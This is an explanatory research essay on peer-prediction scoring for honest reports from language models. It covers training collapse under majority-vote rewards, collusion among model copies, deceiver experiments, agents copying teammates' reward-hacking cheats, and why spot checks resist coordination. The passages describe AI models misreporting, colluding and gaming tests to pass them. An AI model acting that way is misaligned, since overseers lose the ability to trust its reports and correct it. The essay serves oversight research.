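Training starts from the model's existing behavior and changes it gradually, so it may not produce honest reports even if honesty is an equilibrium.

In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied this problem with two respondents who repeatedly receive one of two signals. In each round, a respondent can report the signal honestly, reverse it, or give one of the two answers regardless of the signal. The payment follows a version of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule in which the subtracted term uses the other respondent's report on the previous task.

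They prove that low regret does not guarantee honesty. For any mechanism that bases payments on a fixed number of recent rounds, there are learning methods with vanishing average regret that never lead to honest reports. In the proof, Alice and Bob follow a prearranged sequence of answers that ignores their signals. The sequence is chosen so that neither could have earned noticeably more on average by sticking to any one of the four strategies in hindsight. Chen and colleagues' result about regret therefore does not establish honesty without the additional result about convergence.

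Feng, Yu and Chen also found a large class of learners that do become honest under this payment rule. These learners choose among the four strategies using only the total reward each would have earned so far. They must also satisfy a condition called full exploitation, which roughly means they settle on a strategy once its total is far enough ahead. When honesty has earned more, both respondents choose it more often, which makes it earn still more.

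This is encouraging because the respondents don't have to start out honest or understand the mechanism. But the proof's definition of success includes the case where both respondents reverse every signal, because this earns the same payments as honesty. The proof also applies only to questions with two possible answers and to signals that tend to agree. A language model in training can learn strategies beyond the four in the proof, such as answering differently depending on a question's wording or basing its answers on an irrelevant feature that its peers also detect.

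Developers also often train a single model to play several respondents. Each update then changes all of them at once, so a guarantee that no respondent would gain by changing its strategy alone offers little protection. The closest evidence comes from a simpler kind of training, in which a model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested whether a model trained with this reward could keep improving without being given correct answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such training can raise accuracy at first and then make it collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes.

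*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a sugar solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about the speed of a wheel. The model received the full reward because all its attempts agreed, so it had in effect reached an uninformative equilibrium.

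The score that Qiu and colleagues used would not have rewarded this. If every answer is 0, the expert soon learns to expect 0, and the source's answer does not improve the prediction. But no other answer would have earned more, so the score would not have steered the model back to honest answers.

A model can also become consistent on each question without giving the same answer to all of them. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model initially answers the circle puzzle with 3 on 60% of attempts and 4 on the rest, it will learn to say 3 every time. Subtracting the expert's initial prediction doesn't solve this problem. An expert that can't do the puzzle won't initially give 3 a high probability, so a source that says 3 is rewarded for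 helping the expert predict that the other copies will make the same mistake.

Researchers have found ways to make such training more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewarded agreement between a model's answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. Accuracy remained stable on mathematics problems where ordinary majority-vote training made it fall sharply. Comparing rephrased questions should discourage answers that depend on incidental wording, but a model that misunderstands the circle puzzle may answer 3 to every version. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

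The most direct test of peer prediction in this kind of training is *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026). Feng, Zhang and Nie had three small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba answer questions in turn, then combined their work into a final answer. They measured how much information each response gave about the final answer and used this to adjust the size of each training update. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points without the models being given correct answers or a stronger model as a teacher. The combined answer was usually better than the individual ones, so the models could learn from it. All the tests were in mathematics, where Qiu and colleagues had also found that predictive answers tended to be accurate.

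## Collusion and shared training among AI respondents

Most guarantees in peer prediction concern one respondent who considers lying while the others stay honest. People who want to lie together must agree on a plan and trust one another to follow it. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so if training has taught one copy to deny that it gives in to users, the others will deny it too. This is collusion, even though nobody arranged it and the copies exchanged no messages.

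If ten copies of a model all claim that they never give in, they may be misreporting, or they may all sincerely believe it. A score calculated only from their answers is the same in both cases.

If Alice and Bob are copies, a training update changes both, so realistically either both are honest or both misreport. The 2005 mechanism rewards them more for always saying "good" than for being honest. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule rewards honesty more than always saying "good", but it can reward them even more if both judge products by the colour of their packaging.

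### Runs with several deceivers

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion, but they tested what happens as deceivers become more common. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions, and the researchers told one, two or three of them to give false but convincing answers. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants. When two or three participants were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher, so training on these scores would have rewarded deception. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but the results were mixed when there were three.

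These comparisons are between different participants in the same run. The researchers also asked whether a participant would earn more by being honest if everyone else's answers stayed the same. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose the sources earn the following amounts for each target:

| | Honest target | Deceptive target |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Deceptive source | −0.10 | 0.25 |

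With three deceivers, the honest participant has three deceptive targets and earns 0.30. Each deceiver has two deceptive targets and one honest target and earns 0.40. The deceivers therefore rank higher, but a deceiver who switched to honesty would earn 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.70.

Ranking models by score requires honest participants to score higher than deceptive ones within a run. The equilibrium theorem instead concerns what a participant gains by switching strategies. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, switching to honesty raised a participant's score overall at every mix of honest and deceptive participants. But copies with the same weights would have to switch together.

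The deceivers were also less coordinated than they could have been. Each had instructions to answer falsely, but the instructions didn't specify which false answer to give. Copies that had learned to give the same false answer would predict one another better, and might do well even with the smaller expert.

### An expert that expects honesty

Qiu and colleagues' theorem says that no equilibrium pays a participant more than honesty does. Their proof assumes that the expert knows how the participants are behaving and adjusts its probabilities accordingly. Applying their score to Alice and Bob shows what can happen if it doesn't. (This calculation is not in their paper.)

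Suppose the expert learned its probabilities from honest reviewers and never changes them. It gives Bob a 50% chance of saying "good" before it reads Alice's report, and a 68% chance if she says "good". If both are honest, Alice earns 0.066 on average. If both always say "good", she earns

ln(0.68 / 0.50) = 0.307

every time. She can't gain by reporting a bad impression, because that would earn her ln(0.32 / 0.50) = −0.446. Always saying "good" is therefore stable, and it pays more than four times as much as honesty.

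If the expert learns what Alice and Bob are doing, it assigns probability 1 to Bob saying "good", whatever Alice reports. Alice then earns ln(1 / 1) = 0. The theorem's guarantee about the highest payoff therefore doesn't extend to a frozen expert.

The experts in the experiments had fixed weights, but the three earlier answers in each prompt gave them some chance to adjust. After seeing three "good" reports from Bob, an expert might give him a 90% chance of saying "good" again, and a 95% chance after reading Alice's report. Alice would then earn 0.054, slightly less than she would for honesty. Whether three examples have this much effect depends on the expert.

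Examples can also make the problem worse. Suppose Alice and Bob judge products by their packaging, which is red half the time and blue the other half. An expert that learns from the examples that they always agree, but not why, might give Bob a 50% chance of saying "good" before reading Alice's report and nearly 100% after reading that Alice said "good". Alice would then earn about 0.69. A weak expert may be especially likely to miss a pattern that stronger participants share.

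### Mixed panels and separate experts

Using models from different developers prevents all the respondents from having the same weights. Qiu and colleagues tried this with three honest and three deceptive participants, which were versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. Weaker experts were again better at telling the two groups apart. Since neither group had a majority, this is evidence that the scores don't simply favour the majority.

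Models from different developers can still share misconceptions and habits. They make correlated errors and sometimes even agree about random strings. The asker should therefore measure how often the models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, and not count each developer as an independent source.

Using an expert from outside the panel is also sensible, because it is less likely to have learned the same way of misreporting. The evidence for choosing a weak expert is less clear. Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of Mistral-7B. The honest copy scored higher on 77% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, 72% with SmolLM-360M and 53% with Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B are about the same size but gave very different results, so Mistral's failure with several deceivers may not have been due to its size.

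There is a further reason for caution about tests with only two participants. For any two answers a and b, the rules of probability give

P(b | a) / P(b) = P(a | b) / P(a)

The logarithms of the left and right sides are the scores for answers a and b, respectively. An expert with consistent probabilities would therefore give both participants the same score on every question. The experts that favoured honesty must have had probabilities that were inconsistent in a helpful way. This inconsistency is useful for detecting deception, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to last if models train against the scores.

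### Cheating learned from teammates

Seeing each other's work can also influence respondents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

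When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the system had accepted it. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents copied cheats partly because the cheats had been accepted. They copied the same cheat less often when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance (68%, compared with 96%). When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that a teammate's code also shows them how to cheat.

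The behaviour also spread through networks of 256 agents, even though no submission had a label. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

These agents were writing code rather than reporting beliefs, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, the results are good evidence that a respondent's honesty can depend on what it sees its peers do. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

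In peer prediction, hiding respondents' answers and scores from one another can prevent this kind of influence, but it doesn't help with copies that have already learned the same policy.

### Payments that resist coalitions

Jurca and Faltings tried to design payments that make collusion unprofitable. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, and later in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), they had a computer search for payments that satisfy a list of conditions, instead of starting from a standard scoring rule. This method requires the designer to know how respondents' signals are related.

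An invented example shows how such payments can work. Four reviewers try a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each gets the right impression 80% of the time. Alice's payment depends on how many of the other three say "good":

| Alice's report | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $0.10 | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| "Bad" | $0 | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |

If the others are honest, Alice expects to earn about 34 cents for an honest report and 19 cents for a lie. If everyone always says "good", they all earn nothing. Any one of them could earn 10 cents by switching to "bad", so always saying "good" is no longer an equilibrium.

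But the reviewers can still collude by taking different roles. If three always say "good" and one always says "bad", the first three earn $1 each and the fourth earns 10 cents. None of them can gain by switching alone, and their average of 77.5 cents is more than twice what honesty pays. Copies of a model could do this without communicating if their prompts gave them different numbers or names.

According to Kong and colleagues, if respondents coordinate before receiving their signals, Jurca and Faltings's payments usually make honesty the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy and nobody randomises. If respondents can coordinate afterwards, there are always several equilibria, and Jurca and Faltings left open whether payments could make honesty the most profitable of them.

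Other researchers assume that some respondents will be dishonest whatever the payments. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) on crowds that include such adversarial respondents. Any such method needs some limit on how many there are or what they can do. If 60% of respondents coordinate on answers that look honest, no one can tell from the reports alone that the other 40% are the honest group.

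### Cheap shared signals

Respondents who don't intend to deceive may still take shortcuts, such as grading essays by their length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that such shortcuts are a problem for any peer prediction mechanism that works without information about how the signals are distributed.

Suppose grades based on length follow exactly the same statistical pattern as grades based on careful reading. A mechanism that rewards students based only on the grades they give must then reward both equally. Grading by length spares students the effort of reading, so every student is better off if they all do it. So no mechanism of this kind can guarantee that honesty is the most attractive equilibrium.

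A signal that takes little effort to get can also earn a higher reward than an honest review, even before counting the effort saved. Judging by packaging does this under both the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule and Kong's determinant mechanism. With four tasks, Kong's mechanism gives an average reward of 0.25 for judging by packaging, compared with 0.0324 for honest reviews. Kong's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each respondent has only one signal about each task.

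Training a language model could favour the shared feature simply because copies agree about it more reliably than about the truth, even if the feature is no easier to detect.

### Subtracting a known model's answer

If the asker knows what the low-effort signal is, the asker can correct the score for it. Zhang and colleagues developed a method for cases where people paid to label data copy their answers from a language model. The asker gets its own answers from a model, then compares workers' labels only across questions to which that model gave the same answer.

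Suppose a model calls half of a set of comments toxic, and two workers copy its labels. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule would give them 0.5, as it does for judging by packaging. Zhang and colleagues' method separately scores the comments the model called toxic. Both workers call all of these toxic, so their labels match just as often across different comments as on the same comment, and they score 1 − 1 = 0. Workers who read the comments can still get a positive score by agreeing about which ones the model got wrong.

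The method protects against every way of using the model only if the answers the asker gets from the model account for nearly all the agreement between cheaters. This assumption failed in tests, because two answers from the same model were still related after accounting for a third. A weaker assumption generally held when the asker used the same model as the cheaters. It was enough to protect against workers who copy some answers or guess, but not against those who form their own opinion and then combine it with the model's.

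Zhang and colleagues added simulated cheaters to four sets of real human labels and measured how often a randomly chosen genuine worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. On judgments of which of two AI replies was better, with some cheaters using GPT-4, the correction raised this figure from 70% to 85%. On three sets of labels for offensive or hateful comments, it raised the figure by only one or two percentage points. An asker who doesn't know which model the cheaters used can repeat the calculation with several models and take each worker's lowest score.

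The method is harder to apply when the respondents are language models. An honest copy of the asker's model can add little to that model's earlier answers, so it would score close to zero, just like a worker who copied. The correction could help find a respondent with additional information, but it can't show whether the model's usual answer is honest.

### Checking some answers

Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of reports against a trusted source. Respondents earn more when a report matches that source, and receive a fixed payment when nobody checks their report. Their pay doesn't depend on what other respondents say, so they gain nothing by coordinating.

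Suppose a teaching assistant is as accurate as the students, who each get the right impression of an essay 80% of the time. For checked essays, the students are paid by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, at $10 per point, for agreeing with the assistant. An honest student earns an average of $1.80 for a checked essay, while one who uses an irrelevant feature earns nothing. If careful reading costs the student the equivalent of 36 cents, the share of essays to check must be more than

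0.36 / 1.80 = 20%

Doubling the payment would halve this share.

It might seem that using peer prediction for the unchecked essays would reduce the need for checks, but here it does the opposite. If all the students use the same irrelevant feature, they earn $5 for each unchecked essay. Honest students earn $1.80 whether or not the essay is checked, or $1.44 after the cost of reading. To make honesty more attractive, the asker must check enough essays that

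(1 − p) × $5 < $1.44

where p is the share checked. This requires checking more than 71% of the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that, under some general conditions, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the most attractive equilibrium. Their result covers all the mechanisms they knew of in 2016 that don't require knowledge of the signals' distribution. They also report that a system with fixed payments and occasional checks worked well over three years in a large university class.

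Spot checks suit copies of a language model because a copy gets no more reward when all the copies share its policy than when it follows that policy alone. But the trusted reports used for checking must be free of systematic mistakes, or training will teach the models to predict those mistakes. The models also mustn't be able to tell which questions the asker can check, since they could answer those honestly and misreport on the rest. Hiding this may be difficult if the asker can check only easy questions.
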